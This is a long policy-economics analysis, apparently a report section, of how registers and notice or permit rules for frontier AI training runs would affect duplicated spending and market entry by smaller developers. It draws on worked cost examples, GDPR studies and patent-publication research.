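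Moonshot's experience does support part of the argument. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It planned to release the weights so that other organisations could run the model on their own chips. Moonshot had a very good model but too little computing capacity, a problem that had nothing to do with registration and that abolishing a register would not solve.

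However, a register could increase the advantage that incumbents get from their safety and governance procedures, which Azoulay and colleagues include among the complementary assets. An incumbent that already has a safety team, written procedures and a set of tests could meet new requirements cheaply, while C would have to build all of this first.

### The cost of filing

Suppose filing costs $5 million, including lawyers and any safety work the law requires with it. That is 0.25% of A's $2 billion run, but 5% of a $100 million run. An entrant below the compute threshold pays nothing. On the earlier assumptions about chips, a $100 million run would fall just below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP but well above the European one.

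Incumbents can also spread the cost over more runs. If $4 million of the $5 million pays for reusable procedures, A spends $6 million on filing for two runs, or 0.15% of the runs' combined cost of $4 billion.

Describing the fee as 5% of a run's cost exaggerates the burden, because final runs are a small part of most budgets. For MiniMax, $5 million would have been 1.6% of its costs in the first nine months of 2025. The fee would stop C only if C expected a profit of less than $5 million from its run. An investor who puts $100 million into a frontier model is presumably hoping for much more.

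$5 million is probably far too high for a notice that gives only the date, place and amount of computation. The larger costs would come from testing, audits and security, so critics who call registration expensive are often objecting to the duties that follow it. Their objection is fair if the law makes those duties inseparable from the filing.

### Apps and websites after Europe's data protection law

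The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the most useful test of whether a costly technology law favours large companies. It restricts how businesses use personal data and sets fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The researchers explain that developers launch an app if they expect it to earn more than it costs to make, and GDPR both raised costs and reduced revenue. Since nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, developers abandoned some that would have succeeded as well as some that would have failed. *Impacts of the European Union's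 Data Protection Regulations*, NBER's summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

These estimates may be much too high. The law applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based, so unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) replies that Apple's store had no similar drop, although the law covered its apps too. Google had been removing outdated apps and tightening its reviews since 2017. The paper concludes that separating the law's effect from that of Google's policy would be nearly impossible without more data from Google.

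Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app and decided not to launch it. Google's clean-up can't easily explain these answers, so the law did deter some developers. But the survey missed developers who had already gone out of business, and nobody knows how much of the overall fall the law caused.

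A second study looked directly at concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France. They recorded which outside companies, or vendors, supplied services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. The table shows changes from the level before the law took effect:

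| | Use of vendors, one week later | Use of vendors, end of 2018 | Concentration, one week later | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | Down 15% | Back to earlier level | Up 17% | Back to earlier level |
| Advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most relative to their rivals. The websites themselves preferred the large vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered better products or seemed legally safer. Users' choices about consent didn't explain these shifts.

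Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, so outside advertising the data show a temporary shock, not entrenchment. But regulators hardly enforced the law against this industry in 2018 and issued it no fines until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last longer. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could have hidden some lasting damage. Johnson and colleagues had no price data, so their study can't show whether the larger vendors charged more.

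The app results would be a poor guide to the effects of a notice register for AI. Many apps earn very little, so even a modest cost can make them not worth keeping. The GDPR also reduced what companies could earn from data: 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. But a notice of a planned run doesn't restrict what C can sell.

The vendor results are more relevant to rules that make customers responsible, such as Hadfield's proposed penalties for buyers who don't check a model's registration. Under such penalties, a cautious bank might choose A over C because it trusts A to keep its registration valid, even if both are properly registered and C's model is better for the job. C would lose that sale even if filing cost it little.

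### Waiting for a permit

A permit would probably hurt C much more than a filing fee would. If C's $100 million run takes a hundred days, a month of waiting with idle chips costs $30 million, six times the filing cost. A and B have other work for their chips while they wait.

A and B have to wait as well, so C falls no further behind if all the waits are equal. They may not be, because A will have been through the process before, its staff may know the officials, and its second application can reuse much of the first. C might spend weeks answering questions that A learned to answer years ago. Losing that time would hurt C because models become outdated so quickly.

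A national permit might even narrow the lag between open-weight models and the frontier. Moonshot would not need American permission to train in China, so a long American queue could help it catch up with A and B, while a new American developer would have to wait in the queue with them. Someone looking only at the lag might conclude that competition was healthy, even though it had become harder for new American developers to enter.

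### Showing a small developer's plans to large ones

Under a public notice rule, C would tell A and B about its run months in advance. If C planned a model for bookkeeping, A could add more bookkeeping tasks to its own post-training, or offer C's likely customers a long contract before C had anything to sell.

Whether A would bother depends partly on how precisely it can target price cuts. In the earlier example, A sold 10 billion units of work a year at $1 each, at a cost of $0.40. Say C hopes to win 200 million of those units at $0.90. If A ignores C, it loses $120 million of profit a year. If A matches C's price for everybody, it loses $1 billion, so it would do better to leave C alone. A newcomer that commits to staying small therefore gives a large rival little reason to fight, a strategy that Judith Gelman and Steven Salop described in 1983 and called judo economics. Filing notice of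 a modest run could even help C make that commitment.

But if A can offer the lower price only to the customers C is after, it can keep them all for $20 million. AI developers give large customers individual discounts, so C couldn't assume that A would let it take those customers. The notice would give A several months to arrange the discounts.

Even without registration, C can't keep its plans entirely secret, because it has to hire researchers, rent chips and talk to investors. Registration would also let C read A's and B's notices and avoid the markets they were heading for. But the exchange would still favor A and B, because everyone already assumes that they will train large models, whereas some of their managers may never have heard of C. A confidential register would avoid this problem, but C would learn nothing from it about its rivals.

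### Losing investors after a large rival files

A's notice could hurt C before C files anything. Suppose C needs $100 million to train its bookkeeping model, which will be worth $300 million if A stays out of that market but only $60 million if A enters. C's investors would expect to break even if they put the chance of A entering at about 83%.

| Investors' estimate of the chance that A will enter | Expected value of C's model | Do they fund it? |
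|---|---|---|
| 20%, after notices that point to other markets | $252 million | Yes |
| 60%, from rumours | $156 million | Yes |
| 90%, after A files a notice for the same market | $84 million | No |

If A does train the model, the notice has probably saved C's investors from a loss and may have prevented some duplicated spending, though customers lose the competition that C would have provided. If A was bluffing, or later changes its plans, customers get neither model. Notices can also help C. If they show that A and B are planning for other markets, C's investors have a better reason to pay for its run.

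There is very little direct evidence about how investors would react to a rival's registered plan. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Jia and colleagues showing that the GDPR coincided with lower venture capital investment in European technology firms, but those investors were reacting to a new law. Studies of acquisitions are slightly more relevant. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that venture investment fell in start-ups similar to ones that Google and Facebook had bought, but Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer found a short-lived rise after acquisitions by the largest technology companies. Even conclusive findings about acquisitions would leave the effect of notices uncertain, because a planned training run is a weaker signal than a completed purchase.

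### Influence over the rules

Companies can benefit from a rule by shaping how officials apply it, which political scientists call regulatory capture. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major national airline).

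The board could refuse an airline permission to fly, so its record is a serious warning about requiring permits for training runs. The record is less relevant to a rule that only requires developers to notify an agency, because the agency would have no application to reject. Incumbents could still lobby over what information the form requires, which tests a developer must describe, and when a filing counts as complete. If officials adopt the tests that A already runs, A will have almost no extra work, while C may need a new department.

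Incumbents are already helping to design AI oversight. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind first proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and that other AI leaders endorsed it. This doesn't prove bad motives. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them, and a regulator that refused to consult these experts would probably write worse rules.

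Keeping the government out doesn't guarantee an open market either. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that AI depends on cloud services, search engines and app stores, whose markets became more concentrated even though the United States never properly regulated them. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also calls for regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

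### The argument over a slowdown in 2026

The dispute sharpened after Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing development. On 21 September, OpenAI then called for international technical standards led by the United States. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that critics saw these moves as partly designed to entrench incumbents, and names Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, among the sceptics. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the same fear, that a slowdown would consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others were trying to catch up. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the developers' commercial interests explain these moves more than the technology does. A slowdown would save them some of the money they spend racing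 one another.

Whether a pause would protect incumbents depends on who has to pause. If only the leaders paused for six months, a follower three months behind could catch up halfway through, weakening the leaders' position, provided it could keep up its pace without new frontier models to learn from. If the pause covered every run above a compute threshold, followers would have to stop when they reached it, and the leaders would keep their customers, chips and any better models they had not yet released. Licensing could also protect the leaders if officials approved familiar companies first. The critics are therefore right to worry about an industry-wide freeze or a licence, particularly one that the leaders help to write.

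Supporters of light notice duties can answer that they propose neither. A notice doesn't stop C from training, and Belfield expected the burden to be light. Exemptions strengthen this answer. Under New York's revenue test, an entrant with no sales could train a $2 billion model without registering.

An exemption based only on computation protects C less well, because C might need a very large first run to compete at all. It would then have to make the same filing as A without A's revenue to pay for it. Exempting C, whether by revenue or computation, also would not protect it from the effect of A's public notice on C's investors, because A would still have to file.

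## Design choices and their effects on spending and entry

A government setting up a register has to decide who must file, what triggers the duty to file, when filings are due, who can read them and whether filing gives a developer any rights. Few combinations of these choices would stop one developer from repeating another's work, and most of those would make it harder for new developers to enter.

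### Registering developers or runs

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American rules should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

A register that only listed frontier developers would save no money, because developers would learn nothing from it about each other's next runs. But officials could ask the listed developers to report regularly on all their research, including the experiments that a register of final runs leaves out. Officials would also not have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, as they would with a register of runs. A register of runs covers only about a tenth of research compute, but it is the only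 kind that could lead one developer to cancel a particular run because of another's plans.

A $1 billion threshold would exempt a company the size of MiniMax, as well as C if C planned a $100 million run. Unlike New York's revenue test, it would cover C if C raised $2 billion for its first run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that exempting small companies would reduce the pressure towards concentration.

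The two approaches are fairly easy to combine. A law could require companies that spend above a set amount to report each large run.

### Compute, spending or capability as the trigger

Compute thresholds require many definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation it used to generate synthetic data, and whether it should count work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. States could answer differently, and developers could move work into whichever stage a state doesn't count. The register would then create a new kind of waste if moving the work made training more expensive.

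Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticizes most rules of the time for assuming that bigger pre-training runs were the main source of progress, when developers were starting to get better results by letting models reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Missing such models is a serious problem for a safety rule, but it matters less for a register meant to save money, because a model that stays under a compute threshold is usually cheap to duplicate.

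Officials can check spending against a company's accounts. A developer might split its research among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier.

A capability trigger would come closest to identifying duplication, since two models are substitutes if they can do the same work. But it is a poor trigger for registering planned runs because it can't apply before a model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

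Whichever trigger they choose, governments could reduce the burden by accepting one another's filings, as McKernon and colleagues suggest. This would help small developers most, because they spread the cost of filing in several countries over fewer runs.

### Filing at planning, start or completion

Only a notice filed at the planning stage gives other developers time to find different work for their chips instead of duplicating the run. It is also the least reliable kind of notice, because the developer that filed it may change its plans. If the public can read it, it also exposes a new entrant's plans earliest.

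By the day a run starts, A has committed its chips, so its notice is much more believable. If B planned to start a month later, it could still cancel before using any chip time. But it would have only a month to find other work for $2 billion of chip time, so the saving would be smaller. If both developers started on the same day, B would lose $20 million of chip time for each day it took to decide whether to cancel.

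A report at completion can't save any of the cost of runs already under way, but it can include results. Krieger's evidence from drug companies suggests that rivals respond to news of failure, and such a report would be the first useful account of what went wrong. C would also have finished its run before competitors read about it.

A developer could file a short form when planning a run, correct it when training starts and report the results when training ends. The extra work would be small if the form stayed short.

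### Who can read the entry

Officials could keep registry entries confidential but publish totals, such as the number of runs above 10^27 FLOP planned for the next six months. A developer might then realise that its market was crowded, but its rivals would see the same figure, and each might go ahead expecting the others to drop out.

The best evidence on publishing a summary after a delay comes from patents. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 led the US patent office to publish most applications eighteen months after filing, rather than when it granted the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with "twin" European patents unaffected by the law. The law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. Afterwards, highly similar patents overlapped less, distant but related ones overlapped more, and applicants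 abandoned fewer applications. Inventors apparently duplicated one another's work less and built on it more.

In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They counted later applications that an earlier one had blocked, and found that the law reduced duplication in both the American and European patent systems.

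Publication doesn't seem to have discouraged research either. Hegde and colleagues found that companies in fields with longer waits for a patent, which had more to learn from early publication, increased their research spending. A wait one standard deviation longer was associated with a 4% rise. But the model in an earlier version of the study, *Patent publication and technology spillovers*, predicts that new patents will on average be less original and make smaller advances. Research could therefore become less ambitious as duplication falls.

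A patent application describes something that already works, whereas a notice to the register would describe a plan. An inventor who discloses an idea can still get the exclusive right to it, but a developer that published its training methods would get nothing in return, so it would probably object far more to publication than inventors did. An eighteen-month delay before publication is also much too long for AI, because a frontier model usually loses most of its market share well before then.

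If registry entries described methods, publishing them in full would prevent more repetition, but it would also let rivals copy a developer's ideas before the developer had earned anything from them. McKernon and colleagues add that sharing technical data could encourage races and help careless developers build dangerous models.

A small company is safest if nobody can read about its training run until its model is on sale. But other companies can save money by not duplicating a rival's current run only if they read about it months before the rival's model goes on sale. The same publication delay for every company can't achieve both, although a law could delay publication for small companies alone.

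### No right, a short right or a permit

A short exclusive right is a poor compromise between a simple notice and a long claim. Under the earlier assumptions about how quickly models lose sales, a one-month head start is worth $2.3 billion to A, which is more than the training run costs. Making B wait that month saves it only about $170 million through falling training costs, or a twelfth of the cost of the run.

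If a government required a permit instead, it could shorten the wait by automatically approving applications unless officials object within thirty days. C would lose no chip time if it could apply before renting its chips. But officials may want to see a chip contract as proof that the plan is serious, and C would then be paying rent while it waited.

### Limiting the abuse of priority

If a government gives early filers a right, it can add conditions that discourage empty claims, though none of these conditions solves the whole problem.

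**Refundable deposits.** Suppose A deposits 5% of the cost of its $2 billion run, or $100 million, and gets it back when the run starts. Tying up that money for six months costs A about $5 million at 10% annual interest. A company with no intention of training would lose the full $100 million if it won the claim. But A would also lose it if it cancelled for a good reason. If new experiments showed that the model would be worth only $1.95 billion, A should cancel the run. With the deposit at stake, it would go ahead, because it would lose $50 million by training and $100 million by cancelling. Officials could refund most of the deposit to developers that withdrew early. The deposit still might not deter an incumbent that filed only to delay its rivals, because protecting sales of its existing model might be worth far more than $100 million.

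**Milestones.** The registry could require developer A to show a chip contract when it files, start training within six months, and use a fifth of its planned computation in the first thirty days of training. A hundred-day run would normally have used 30% by then, so an honest developer could meet that target, but a run started only to keep the claim could not. These deadlines are far shorter than those satellite operators face. If A missed its start date, developer B could begin at once only if it had kept its chips and staff ready, and then A's claim would have saved B very little. Milestones also favour incumbents, which already have chip contracts, and encourage developers to spend money early to prove that their plans are real.

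A claim that expires sooner does less harm. But most of its value comes in the first few months, so cutting A's head start from twelve months to three would reduce the value only from $10 billion to $5.6 billion, and developers would still race to file. The law would also need to require a gap between one claim and the next.

**Limits on filings.** Limiting each corporate group to one claim would stop A from filing through dozens of subsidiaries. A ban on selling claims would deter companies that filed only to resell, as Tongasat did with satellite positions. C can't yet use a claim, so the ban would also remove its only way to profit from the system.

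**Compulsory licences.** These would prevent A from blocking a better model, but officials would have to set the fee. In the example where models sell for fifteen months, B's run earns it a profit of about $440 million and leaves society about $310 million worse off. If B had to pay a fee equal to the difference, $750 million, it would go ahead only with runs that were worth their cost to society. To calculate that fee, officials would need to know, before either model existed, how much profit A would lose and how much customers would gain. If they set the fee too low, the duplication would return. A flat fee of $750 million would also rule out a $100 million run.

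**Auctions.** Selling the right would remove the reason to file early. Five developers competing for an $8.2 billion claim might spend about $6.6 billion on the contest, whereas in an auction the winning bid would go to the public. But the winner could still keep others out and might not have the best plan. In the earlier example, A loses about twice as much when a rival enters as the rival earns, so A would outbid the rival just to preserve its position. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described this result in 1982. The government could reserve some claims for entrants, but it could also raise more money by selling broader claims, which would be worse for everyone else.

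### Sharing research directly

Most duplicated spending probably occurs in experiments, so publishing results and failures could save more than a register of final runs. But having to publish could also discourage developers from running experiments. Suppose an experiment costs $50 million and produces a method that would be worth $80 million to developer A if it kept the method secret, but only $40 million each to A and a rival, B, if both had it. A would run the experiment if it could keep the result to itself. If it had to publish, it would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't run the experiment, even though the method would be worth $80 million to A and B together and might also benefit their customers.

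Failed methods are easier for a developer to share because it has already decided not to use them. But it may still be reluctant, since it benefits if a competitor wastes $50 million finding out the same thing. A legal duty to report failures could overcome that reluctance, but it would produce a lot of vague descriptions.

If A and B trained one model together, society would lose an attempt, just as if B cancelled its run. They could avoid this by sharing only what they both need, such as environments where models practice using office software, and training separate models. This would reduce the cost of both runs without reducing customers' choices, as long as A and B didn't use the venture to agree on prices or release dates. C would benefit only if it could join on reasonable terms.

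Shared public computing helps entrants more than it prevents duplication. *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet* (Rikap, 2024) reported that the European Commission proposed €3.3 billion by 2027 for "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with services for training models. That would pay for about two runs like A's, so it would not support many European rivals at the frontier. It could fund much of C's work, and the government could require users to publish their results in return for free computing time.

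The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 and would spread power among more companies and countries. One of its supplements, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, recommends "total research transparency" as part of a deal between the United States and China. Nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs would become public immediately. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres. People outside would bid for a connection limited to about one megabyte a second, and everything they took out would go into a free public database. Anyone could also buy computing time in the data centres and have the same access as the developers' own researchers.

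This would be much better for C than any register, because C could see what A had tried, avoid A's failures and run its own experiments on A's latest models. B would also have little reason to repeat an experiment it could watch A perform. The AI Futures Project expects several companies to catch up with the leaders as a result.

A would have much less reason to pay for new methods, however. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* accepts that total transparency would "neuter commercial incentives to develop new AI algorithms" and calls this a feature, because slower algorithmic progress is one of its aims. It also expects developers' profits to fall dramatically in the short run. Someone who shares that aim may accept the loss of research, but anyone who only wants to avoid waste should count the abandoned experiments against total transparency, since some of them would have been worthwhile.

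The group also considers less open versions. In one, only edited reports, finished models and people could leave the research sites. The group very roughly estimates that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak out under this version, compared with 67% under total transparency. In another, the researchers would also have to stay inside. The estimate then falls to 14%, so even strict secrecy would only partly protect A.

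The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a milder domestic version. Developers would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. The share would begin at about 5% and might rise to 25%. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, 5% would be about $500 million a quarter. Officials wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from other work, because a developer that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The rule could reduce duplication in safety research, where developers have less to lose by sharing, while leaving most commercial research secret.

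On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, was enthusiastic about total transparency but thought a more limited system of outside auditors was more likely, because total transparency would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Auditors could check whether developers were following the rules, but they would not save one developer any money if they had to keep another's results confidential.

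### Three designs compared

In each of the following designs, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research register any large training run six months before it starts.

With a confidential notice, only officials can read a run's date, place and amount of computation. With a delayed public summary, developers file the same notice, and officials publish a short account of the run's purpose, approximate size and main failed approaches when the run ends or the developer abandons it.

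A twelve-month exclusive claim lets the first developer to file stop anyone else from starting a run above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer must pay a $100 million deposit, show a chip contract and start its run within six months. Each corporate group can hold only one claim and can't sell it, and nobody can file a new claim for twelve months after the claim ends.

The comparison depends on these assumptions:

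1. Without a register, A and B each train on time for $2 billion. C trains a $100 million bookkeeping model just below 10^26 FLOP, and its total research budget is small enough that it never has to file.
2. If B cancels, it finds equally valuable work for its chips and saves the full $2 billion.
3. A wins the exclusive claim and starts on time. B then has an even chance of cancelling or of training the same model six months late for $1.2 billion.
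4. A and B each spend $300 million to get the evidence for a claim sooner.
5. Final runs make up a tenth of research compute for A and B and a quarter for C. Other research therefore costs A and B $18 billion each and C $300 million.
6. Public summaries let each developer skip 2% of that other research. This is below Chandonia and Brenner's estimate for protein laboratories, which had more reason to cooperate.
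7. One successful run is worth $20 billion to society and a second adds nothing. The chance of success is either 40% or 90% for each run, independently of the other.
8. Filing costs nothing, delays do no harm, and publication doesn't make developers do less research.

| | Confidential notice | Delayed public summary | Twelve-month claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings on final runs | None | None | $1.4 billion |
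| Savings on other research | None | $726 million | None |
| Extra spending to win the claim | None | None | $600 million |
| Net money saved | None | $726 million | $800 million |
| Attempts lost, on average | None | None | Half a run |
| Value of the lost attempts | None | None | $0.9 billion if success is 90% likely, $2.4 billion if it is 40% likely |
| C's position | Unchanged | Saves $6 million and keeps its own plans private | Can train its bookkeeping model, but nothing above the threshold while A's claim lasts |

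The exclusive claim saves slightly more money than the public summary, but the lost attempts cost more than it saves. Society ends up $100 million worse off if runs are 90% likely to succeed and $1.6 billion worse off if they are risky. In the first case, the claim would break even if A and B together spent $500 million on winning it instead of $600 million. If B always waited instead of cancelling, no attempt would be lost and the claim would save $200 million. But customers would then go without B's model for six months, and the table doesn't include that loss.

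The estimated saving from the public summary is little better than a guess. The summary would save about $180 million if it let developers skip 0.5% of their other research, and about $1.45 billion if it let them skip 4%. The saving would disappear if developers wrote useless summaries, or if publication stopped them from doing research worth more than the repetition it prevented. Whatever the exact percentage, the public summary has the advantage of addressing the largest part of the research budget without stopping anybody from training.

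### A test that a government could fix in advance

Officials would first need baseline data, little of which is public. Reporting on an index of thirteen companies' transparency, Stanford University (2025) found the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training compute. A government could therefore spend the first year collecting confidential notices and publishing nothing. Developers would report their planned and cancelled runs, the reasons for cancelling, and their spending on final runs, experiments and data. Officials could then measure any later savings against that year.

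The government should also choose which outcomes to measure before that year begins. For spending, it could measure the share of research compute used for work a rival has already done. Independent reviewers would have to judge which projects were similar, preferably without knowing who ran them or how they turned out. The government should also count separate attempts at the same goal, since a fall in spending could mean that developers had stopped trying. For entry, it could record how many developers made their first large run, how long they took to raise the money and how far they were behind the leaders.

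The hardest part of evaluating a registration rule is finding a comparison group. Hegde and colleagues could use twin patents in Europe, but a training run has no twin in a country without the rule. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared outcomes before and after the same patent reform, using 29 November 2000 as the cut-off. A government could make a similar comparison for training runs, but it would have very few runs to compare. Suppose five developers plan ten runs a year between them and normally cancel one. If they cancelled three after the rule began, officials might think it was working, but three or more cancellations would happen by chance in about 7% of years. A new model or a change in chip prices in the same month as the rule could also affect cancellations.

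Failed approaches would make a better test because developers have many more of them. Officials could publish a random half of the failures in developers' reports immediately and the rest a year later. If publication prevents repetition, rivals should repeat fewer of the published failures than of the withheld ones. The test would not show whether developers had become more secretive overall, so auditors would have to compare a sample of reports with the developers' own records.

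New developers enter too rarely for an experiment to measure reliably how publishing planned runs affects entry. The government could instead set a threshold for suspending publication, such as two entrants losing investors who cite a rival's filing. An exclusive claim would be even harder to test, because a single claim would affect every frontier developer, leaving no comparison group.

The register should expire three years after the first publication unless legislators vote to renew it. The law could allow renewal of the public summaries only if rivals repeated at least 10% fewer of the published failures and the number of separate attempts had not fallen. Legislators need to set these conditions at the start, because after three years some developers will have learned to benefit from the register and lobby to keep it.
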